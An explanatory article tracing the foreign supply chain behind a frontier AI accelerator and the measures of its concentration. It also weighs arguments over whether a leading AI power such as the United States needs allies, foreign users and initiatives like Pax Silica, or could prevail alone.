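# Dependence of a leading AI power on allies and foreign supply chains

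## What an AI lead is made of and which countries supply it

The United States leads the world in frontier artificial intelligence, the most capable AI systems at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these systems, and American companies also design most of the chips and run most of the cloud data centres behind them. But factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, using printing machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea, and China refines several of the metals that the wider electronics industry needs. Policymakers and researchers disagree about how far such a leader can use its lead without its partners, and about whether it needs allies and foreign customers before it makes sense to try to reach the most powerful AI first.

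A frontier lead is the margin by which one country's best AI systems, and the computing power behind them, exceed everyone else's. Developers need computing power, or compute, both to train a model and to run it for customers. NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026), the yearly report of the largest AI chip company, divides the industry into five layers, each resting on the one before: energy, chips and systems, infrastructure, models, and applications. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, also counts data, code and human ingenuity, and warns that too broad a definition makes it hard for policymakers to set priorities. Dependence on other countries is heaviest in chips, so tracing a single chip's supply chain reveals most of it.

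### One chip, from design to data centre

The B200 is an AI accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations. It belongs to a family that Nvidia, a Californian company, launched in 2024. Nvidia dominates this market: *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of accelerators.

Nvidia's engineers lay out the B200 chip with specialised design software. Three firms hold 74% of the market for such software, and the two largest, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. This work produces a design file, but Nvidia owns no factories to make the chip from it. The company says its strategy is to hire suppliers for every phase of manufacturing.

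The file goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The B200's foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which the research group Epoch AI estimates controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC starts from polished discs of silicon, or wafers, which come mainly from five suppliers, the largest of them Japanese. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, layer by layer, and other machines deposit and etch away material between exposures. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company with important foreign suppliers, sells machines that use it. Most other layers need only the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technique. American firms are strong in the rest of the equipment. Three of them, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are among the five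 companies that together sell about 70% of the machinery in a chip factory.

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC makes the B200 on a version of its 4 nm process. Each B200 needs two dies (pieces of finished silicon) of roughly 800 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI considers 60% the most likely share of dies that size to be usable.

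The dies do the arithmetic, but they sit idle unless data reaches them fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, supplies that data quickly. A B200 carries 192 gigabytes of it. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one working accelerator. TSMC also does this, using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and holds about 90% of the advanced packaging market. Nobody can recover the dies or the memory from a package that fails its test, so mistakes at this step are expensive.

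Contract manufacturers, including the Taiwanese firms Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, assemble and test the finished servers. The servers then go to data centres, very often ones owned by American cloud companies. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and a typical new power plant now waits about five years for a grid connection.

The United States supplies the chip designs, the design software, the cloud services and the AI models, along with much of the machinery used to make the chips. The manufacturing happens mostly in East Asia. Nvidia has begun to move some of it to the United States, with chips from a TSMC plant in Arizona, packaging by Amkor and SPIL, and assembly in Texas, but it still describes its supply chain as "mainly concentrated in Asia".

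### Measuring concentration

Economists measure how much a few suppliers dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in per cent, the index runs from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly (100²). American competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

HBM makes a convenient example because it has only three suppliers. The market researcher Counterpoint Research (2026) put their shares in the last quarter of 2025 at 57% for SK Hynix, 22% for Samsung and 21% for Micron:

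57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by that result gives 2.4, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 firms of equal size. By the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's share had fallen to 50% and Samsung's had risen to 33%, which lowers the index to about 3,900. But both firms are South Korean, and if each country counts as one supplier, the index rose from about 6,700 to about 7,200. The index by firm is useful to a company that hopes to get better terms by making SK Hynix and Samsung compete, but a government that worries about a war in Korea should use the index by country.

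Akimitsu applied the index to the whole chain, with figures as of July 2026:

| Step | Leading supplier and share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Three largest firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Three largest firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea), 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
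| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu sees concentration increasing from mild near the user, where competition authorities look hardest, to severe near the physical inputs, where those authorities mostly have no jurisdiction. The pattern is real but rough, since copper mining, at the base of the chain, scores only 1,206. The index also measures concentration among firms at the top of the chain and among countries further down, a difference that matters a good deal when studying national dependence. The three largest cloud companies are all American, so a cloud index by country would be at least 63², or 3,969. Akimitsu's own index by country for the organisations that produce frontier models rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026. Measured by country, the top of the chain is therefore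 highly concentrated too, with the cloud mostly in American hands and the models in American and Chinese ones.

The figure for models comes from only one service, OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models. Chinese open models drew about 66% of activity there in July 2026. Chinese organisations also released 79 of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, compared with 68 from American organisations. Neither number measures which country has the best model, which is what determines a frontier lead.

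Concentration in a market does not necessarily give the supplier's country power to coerce buyers. An index of 10,000 for EUV machines means that buyers have only one supplier, but coercion also depends on whether the Dutch government would order ASML to stop deliveries and how long the machines already installed would keep running. The index also leaves out the buyers' side of the market. Akimitsu acknowledges that a seller with a large share has little power over price if rivals can enter easily or if the buyer is powerful. Packaging may have such a buyer. TSMC does about 90% of it, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone takes 63% to 70% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so each company would find the other very hard to replace.

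### Why losing an input matters more than paying more for it

A chokepoint is a supply step controlled by so few firms or states that losing it stops everything that depends on it. Akimitsu argues that losing the input a chokepoint supplies is a greater danger than its owner charging more for it. The argument starts from the input's share of the product's cost. If that share is θ and the input's price rises by a fraction g while quantities stay the same, the product's cost rises by a fraction θ × g.

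If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost and its price doubles, the product costs 1% more to make. But if supply of the input stops and nothing can replace it, output falls to zero once stocks run out. Akimitsu's example is gallium, which makes up a negligible part of the cost of the chips that need it.

Memory fits this argument less well because it makes up much of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of that cost to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), $1,100 to packaging and $900 to the two dies. Doubling the price of the dies would therefore raise the cost of a B200 by about 14%, while doubling the price of the memory would raise it by about 45%. Epoch AI also found that memory's share of component spending across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in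 late 2025. At that share, a rise in memory prices would limit how many accelerators a fixed budget can buy. But the B200 reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000, so another $2,900 is at most a tenth of the price. A company racing to train the best model would probably pay that, but it could not buy a working B200 at any price if memory were unavailable.

A partial loss of supply also limits production, because an accelerator of a given design needs its parts in fixed proportions and the industry can finish only as many as the scarcest part allows. If the supply of HBM fell by 30%, manufacturers could complete roughly 30% fewer B200s once they had used up their stocks, however many dies they had.

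The scarcest input to AI chips is not necessarily the one whose loss would do the most damage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on AI chip production that year, since AI companies could in principle have obtained more dies by outbidding the makers of other advanced chips. Losing TSMC's factories would still have stopped nearly all AI chip production. TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages them about eight weeks before, so a halt at the foundry would affect customers after roughly four months, or later if companies held stocks.

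### Dependence as leverage

Nearly all trade makes each side depend on the other to some degree. This dependence is asymmetric when one side would suffer much more than the other if the trade stopped, and that gives the less dependent side political power. The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In Akimitsu's summary, a big country draws smaller ones into trading with it and later uses their reliance on that trade to get its way. Suppose one country sells half its exports to another, and those goods make up 2% of the buyer's imports. Both would lose if the trade stopped, but the seller would be hurt far more, and both governments know it.

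*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that many global networks run through a few central points, and that a state with legal authority over such a point can use it in two ways. It can shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). In AI, a government that could make its cloud companies report who rents large amounts of compute would gain a kind of panopticon effect.

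The United States controls some chokepoints in the AI supply chain and is exposed to others. Since 2022 it has required licences for exports of advanced accelerators to China, and by the end of NVIDIA's 2026 fiscal year, the company considered itself "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data centre market. China has restricted its own exports of gallium.

The danger of relying on a foreign supplier also depends on who the supplier is. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are treaty allies of the United States, and Taiwan is a close partner without a formal defence treaty. None of them has much reason to cut off a country that helps protect it. The more likely dangers are a war, a blockade, an earthquake, or a government asking for concessions on other issues in return for its cooperation. With a rival such as China, the obvious worry is that it will cut off supplies deliberately.

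Firms ration scarce capacity by contract and generally favour customers who commit early. NVIDIA reports that in periods of growth it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure supply. Dependence on a firm can also involve more than price and delivery. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) uses the term "private governance" for cases in which a company's contracts and technical decisions set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. The paper is about the rights of people in the European Union, but a government that relies on a foreign company's cloud or models could be in much the same position.

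### The question in two parts

A frontier-first strategy prioritizes reaching the most capable AI over winning users or market share abroad. Its appeal depends on the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Some supporters go further and hope for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals combined.

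A country pursuing such a strategy may need partners to reach the frontier, to benefit from being there, or both. To train the best system, and to keep doing so, it needs chips, machines, memory, power and money in amounts that grow with each generation. To benefit, it may also need enough compute to run the system widely, customers to pay for the next one, and governments willing to accept how it uses the system. A country can meet the first set of needs without meeting the second. With a large enough stock of accelerators, for example, it might train the best model in the world during a blockade of Taiwan but have too few left to put the model to work.

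## The case that a leader can use its lead alone

Some people who expect transformative AI soon doubt that a shortage of partners would hold the leader back for long. In their view, a capable enough system could supply the workers, weapons, factories and income that the leader now gets partly from others. The country that built it first could then stop worrying about allies and market share. Pieces of this argument appear in several texts, and put together they give it four premises:

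1. Capability compounds, because AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.
2. Progress then becomes so fast that a lead of months turns into a decisive strategic advantage.
3. That advantage replaces what partners provide: labour, industry, military power and money.
4. The leader already has enough chips at home when the moment comes.

The general idea has reached American politics. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that recommendation alongside President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In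 both, the goal is to arrive first. Neither implies that the United States could then do without partners, a conclusion that also requires premises 3 and 4.

### From a few months' lead to a decisive one

The argument's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Katja Grace summarises it in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes for a reading group on the book, a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages would be enough for "complete world domination". Bostrom was writing about projects, which might be companies or government programmes, and later writers apply the term to countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the holder be able to get its preferred outcomes across all levers of power, and adds that it must be able to keep that position indefinitely.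 This matters for a country that imports its chips, because a stockpile might last long enough to meet Bostrom's definition but run out too soon to meet the later one.

Bostrom observed that in past technological races the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. He argued that a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If a rival trails by six months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable when capability doubles every year (2^0.5), and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month (2^6).

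So a lot depends on whether AI systems will shorten the doubling time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case that they will in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that human researchers were making AI algorithms about three times more efficient each year. He argued that a leading company with AGI could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, who could fit ten years of such progress into one, a gain of about 100,000-fold. He thought this might happen by 2028. He considered compute the most serious bottleneck, since the automated researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than the humans had. But he argued that they would use those chips at least ten times as effectively by choosing experiments better, making fewer mistakes and testing more ideas at small scale.

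The argument that a leader can go it alone depends on AI progress accelerating without a growing supply of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI systems can drive without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. If progress accelerates only when the stock of chips grows too, the leader depends more on TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix with each round. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds a coherent path to an explosion driven by software alone, which diminishing returns are unlikely to block. The evidence on compute is mixed. The limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

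The same review concludes that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the necessary threshold by September 2026 but were probably approaching it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes several kinds of explosive growth and allows that self-improvement may produce important gains without any of them. Premise 1 is therefore plausible, but the version that would free a leader from its chip suppliers is the least certain.

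In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could matter as much, and that a lead of months might too in a very rapid intelligence explosion. However, the example is weaker evidence that a country can act alone, because the winning side was a coalition that attacked largely from Saudi soil.

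### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also get its way without fighting, by growing to make up most of the world economy. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the Economic Report of the President, accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but treats this possibility as a limit on its analysis. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is about that possibility.

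A simple calculation shows the attraction. Suppose the leader produces 25% of world output, roughly the American share, and its growth jumps to 30% a year while everyone else continues at 3%. Aschenbrenner thought growth in the tens of per cent plausible. After t years the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's is

(25/75) × (1.30/1.03)^t

This ratio passes 1 after about 4.7 years. From then on the leader produces more than all other countries combined, although it began with a quarter.

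The assumption that carries the result is that the others keep growing slowly. If they pick up the new technology after some delay and also grow at 30%, the leader's share stops rising at that point:

| Years before the others also grow at 30% | Leader's final share of world output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |

A leader only one year ahead would have to triple its economy in that year to reach half. The growth argument therefore holds only if the lead is long or growth is far faster than anything in the example.

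Forethought has a reason to expect faster growth. Once AI and robots do the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate itself rises as it gets bigger. The essay's illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant that is the same for every country. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output. Take a country with 25 units of output growing at 3% and another with 20 units growing at 2.4%. After 30 years the first has 250 units and the second about 71, and a lead of 25% has become a lead of 250%. In the ordinary exponential case, with equal growth rates, the lead would have stayed at 25% forever.

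Forethought's first objection to this picture is that countries that trade extensively behave more like one economy, so the bigger trading bloc grows faster, whatever the size of its members. If the other 75 units in the example combine and have the same technology, they start at 9% growth and reach 750 units after ten years, while the country that started with 25 units has about 36. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output.

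The United States alone produces less than half of world output, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could get it there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The multiple makes sense if it applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3 and give the United States 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

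A second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Forethought gives the example of ASML, without which the United States would have to rediscover all of that company's progress before it could produce more chips. Forethought replies that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand a break in trade. If every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader's share would be unchanged, and a government that expected its economy to double every year might accept a few years of lost income. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

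The reply assumes that the break would hurt everyone equally. If a leader had 60% of world output, and its production fell to a third of its previous level while other countries' production fell to half, its share would drop to exactly 50% and it could no longer be sure of outgrowing anyone. A leader that depends on imported chips has reason to fear that it would lose more than other countries.

### When partners stop mattering

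The claim that partners become unnecessary has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a country that reaches transformative AI first never needs partners again. In the weak form, it still needs them until it passes a threshold, such as having a complete domestic chip industry or producing half of world output.

The strong form of this case appears in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The commenter thinks even a small nation could easily outgrow everyone else if it began the intelligence explosion with a sizeable head start, certainly with years and maybe with months, provided the rest of the world didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. The embargo condition means the country would still depend on its trading partners, even if it needed their goodwill for nothing else.

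Forethought defends something close to the weak form. But if partners can see the threshold coming, they know they will lose their bargaining power once the leader passes it, so they may demand guarantees or withhold supplies while they still can. Forethought considers a similar worry about coalitions. If 51 of 100 equal economies join together and outgrow the other 49, nothing obvious stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or AI-enabled commitments might prevent such a split, but economies that foresee one may be wary of joining the coalition.

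How much time the leader has depends on premise 4. Aschenbrenner expected tens of millions of AI chips to be in operation by 2027, and he wanted the largest clusters to be on American soil. But he compared Taiwan's position to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960, and he feared that an invasion might coincide with the arrival of AGI. How many chips are enough depends on premise 1. If nearly all progress comes from better software, the leader might get far with the chips it already has. If progress continues to need more compute, a stock of chips that was ample at the start becomes too small, and the chips also age. A leader cut off at that stage would have to rebuild the supply chain with the AI it already had.

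Several of the people who most want the United States to win the AI race also want it to have allies. Aschenbrenner calls an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead over its adversaries the main hope, perhaps the only one. He wants a lead of about two years, because a country only two months ahead could not risk slowing down when safety required it. Anthropic's 2026 statement on two scenarios for 2028 attributes the current position of strength to "America and its allies" and credits companies in democratic nations with building the tools. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that Amodei likewise wants democracies to outpace autocracies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which put the first industrial countries far ahead of others, but the policy it describes, dominance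 through technology exports, depends on foreign buyers.

These authors want partners for different reasons. If the United States needs allies mainly for chips and machinery, a sufficiently capable AI might one day make those allies unnecessary (premise 3). Aschenbrenner also wants a safety margin and, later, a nonproliferation regime that other governments will accept, and more factories at home would not provide either.

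### No finish line

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, argues that AI development is continuous, with no threshold that confers omnipotence and no single achievement that would settle the contest. He estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three, and notes that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost monthly in 2025. As a historical comparison, he cites the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years.

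Defenders can answer that their argument requires only a period of very rapid progress, not a finish line. In the earlier doubling example, a leader two and a half months ahead is roughly 15% more capable if capability doubles yearly and nearly six times as capable if it doubles monthly. Graylin's figures predate any such acceleration, so they cannot rule one out, but they do show that the leader may enter it with a small lead.

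The nuclear comparison is harder to dismiss. For four years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and during that time it helped found NATO. One participant in Grace's reading group argued that it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and had chosen not to. Another doubted that such an attack would have succeeded, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Either way, a government with an enormous advantage may be unwilling to use it in the way the theory requires.

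### Rivals who copy

The objection that new technologies usually spread applies much less to a superpower than to a small group. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised it in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He argued that small groups with a technical lead tend to sell or lease their technology, because it is more useful at larger scale, and that bigger groups then overtake them. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. A country with a quarter of world output would need only a threefold jump to match everyone else, though it would have to keep that advantage to itself.

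Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection to its own argument. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, included a graph of performance against compute, and the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and buyers of robots can take them apart. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would have to stop its companies from making many profitable sales abroad. Forethought thinks the United States is not currently coordinated enough to do this. It thinks the most likely group to try is a bloc of the United States and its allies, which would extend today's export controls on AI chips.

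Aschenbrenner was confident in a decisive lead, but he thought in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, and that a researcher could explain the essential algorithms in an hour's call. The LessWrong commenter argues that this will change once AI systems do all the research, because no human will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to get a job in the laboratory. Stolen designs might also be obsolete by the time a rival could use them. There is also some historical evidence that a lead can last. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out in an essay on growth after AGI that Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, although Mali could in principle have copied British industry during those two centuries. But the US government is worried about China, which copied foreign technology and grew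 faster than the countries it copied from.

### Turning capability into goods and force

Even a country with a secret and lasting lead in software needs factories, procurement offices and armies to use it. Forethought argues that AGI would give the United States abundant mental work, while most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials would remain elsewhere. American AI systems would then instruct workers in, say, German factories to build advanced robots, which would be in Germany. The essay leaves open whether American companies could buy the foreign factories and keep the profits. Even if they did, host governments could tax or seize the factories.

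Armed forces are slow to adopt software. Graylin writes that clearing a model for classified American military work can take more than a year, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations in Iran used a model 20 months old. A three-month lead means little if an army needs a year to deploy a new model. A government that believed it was racing for survival might drop the usual procedures, and Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking could disable an enemy's forces before anyone had built a new weapon. Graylin answers that the leader would then have to risk everything on an untested system in an all-out first strike, or lose its advantage within weeks or months.

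Political aims also limit the use of force. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Afghanistan for 20 years, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Few wars are worth a great power's full effort, and better weapons do not determine how much a government will spend on a war or how long voters will support it.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for premise 3. Aschenbrenner believes that better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and missile defence could let a leader destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they were used. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of those forces at once, without having tested the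 plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge AI-driven advantage in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

Rendall and colleagues cite the counterargument that humans may be no more able to judge what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent than gorillas are to predict how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason to avoid certainty, but it gives a government no basis for planning. Fearon's obstacles are specific, and a leader would need good reason to believe it had overcome all of them before risking its own cities.

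An AI lead might provoke a war even if it isn't enough to win one. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a rival that fears a disarming strike may attack first even if no such strike is possible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think the risk would be much greater if the rival's AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and they expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Such a war could cut off the leading country's main source of new chips just when it was counting on its existing stock to be enough.

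## The case that a lead needs allies and foreign users

There are two arguments that a leader needs other countries, and politicians often conflate them. According to the coalition view, reaching the frontier matters most, but only a group of states can get there and stay there. According to the adoption view, a lead is valuable only to the extent that the world builds on it, so a country with the best model but few foreign users has gained very little. The coalition view is mostly about suppliers and the adoption view about customers. Supporters of the two views tend to recommend similar policies towards Japan or Germany, but they disagree sharply about whether to sell chips to China.

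### A coalition of democracies

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner hopes that an alliance of democracies will have a two-year lead, and he proposes a way to use it. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he writes, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would stay out of their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept nonproliferation and safety rules. He wants to avoid a last-ditch attack, and he expects the adversaries to agree because they will know they can't win. His precedent is the nuclear bargain, in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear technology. In a later chapter, he writes that among the allies, Britain would contribute the researchers at Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their part of the chip supply chain, and other democracies a broader industrial base.

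Dario Amodei proposed something similar in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) under the name "entente", a diplomatic word for an understanding between states. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the bargain. Amodei's coalition would recruit members throughout the race, whereas Aschenbrenner would make his offer to adversaries near its end.

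Amodei has since emphasized chips more. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, he argued that export controls would determine whether only the United States and its allies had the most powerful AI, or China had it too. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued against the idea that America wins by spreading its technology to China. He compared doing so to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

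The coalition view relies on two mechanisms. The simpler one is pooled supply, in which no member makes everything an accelerator needs but the members together do. In the Washington Examiner's *America doesn’t have to choose between China and going it alone* (2026), Norman Seip, a retired American general, calls this an advantage, not a dependence to fear. He argues that armed forces get resilience from having several suppliers, not from making everything themselves. His example is memory, which the United States can buy from South Korea and Japan while it builds its own factories. The argument is weaker for EUV lithography, because the alliance has only one supplier of the machines.

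The other mechanism is effective export controls. A ban on selling something to China has little effect if another country sells a substitute, so every country with a substitute has to join. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, gives an idea of what joint controls can do. TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nm is more than 11 times the 7 nm capacity of Huawei and SMIC, its closest Chinese competitors. Chinese accelerators will also need Chinese high-bandwidth memory once stocks of foreign memory run out. Even the machines already in Chinese factories depend on foreign spare parts and servicing.

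The United States may not need its allies' goodwill if it can compel their companies to comply. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would use American jurisdiction over foreign companies to make Dutch and Japanese toolmakers stop servicing restricted machines in China. Compulsion would work only as long as those companies needed American parts or customers more than Chinese ones.

Supporters of the coalition view would expect the leader's advantage to shrink if it dropped its partners, because its own supply of new chips would fall and its former partners would have less reason to keep chipmaking machines and memory from China. The Netherlands, for example, would only have to become neutral and sell to everyone. Rhodium cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. If the American stock stopped growing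 and China's doubled every year, China would catch up after about 2.3 years (log₂ 5). China probably couldn't double its stock that quickly under today's controls, but the controls would be weaker without partners.

### Would anyone win?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, rejected the entente in *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion* (October 2024). The plan assumes that the coalition will control what it builds. Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to control AI smarter than humans, and that nothing suggests researchers will find out before companies build it. He calls the competition a suicide race rather than an arms race, which would leave the winner better off than the loser, because he thinks both sides lose as soon as either builds such AI. He wants the United States and China each to ban uncontrollable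 systems at home, for its own safety, and to keep developing "tool AI", systems that people can control.

Amodei replied to this kind of objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he did not name Tegmark. He thinks stopping is unrealistic because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. But he argues that denying those countries chips for a few years would give the democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner had already dismissed a treaty as fanciful, arguing that any country could break out of one too easily when a lead of months might be decisive.

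Tegmark's proposal depends less on treaties than Aschenbrenner assumes in his answer. A government that expected to lose control of its own AI would have no reason to break out. But both governments would have to believe this, and keep believing it while the systems made them richer and safer.

Amodei's buffer also has to be long enough to allow a pause. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. According to Rhodium Group, Chinese models have trailed American ones by between three and fourteen months since 2023. A fourteen-month lead would leave room for the pause, but a leader only three months ahead would fall behind if it paused, and Tegmark's description of the race would be hard to dispute. The entente therefore needs tight export controls for safety as well as victory, and it needs the allies to achieve them.

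### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to such a coalition is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, records its growth. Seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement about expanding access to AI. The European Union joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands as a member. Taiwan is not a member but attended the June summit, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026).

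On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which provides for five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the protection of technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation, with no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. The signatories included South Korea, India and two Gulf states, but not Taiwan, the Netherlands or the European Union. Taiwan and the Netherlands are two of the three places that matter most for making accelerators. The declaration also does not require its signatories to enforce the same export controls.

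Countries have signed on to Pax Silica, but there is less evidence of spending. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no record of how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be about 0.15% of the $165 billion that TSMC plans to invest in Arizona. The organisers hope for much more from foreign investors such as Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates, but ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* argues that the fund needs a few early successes first.

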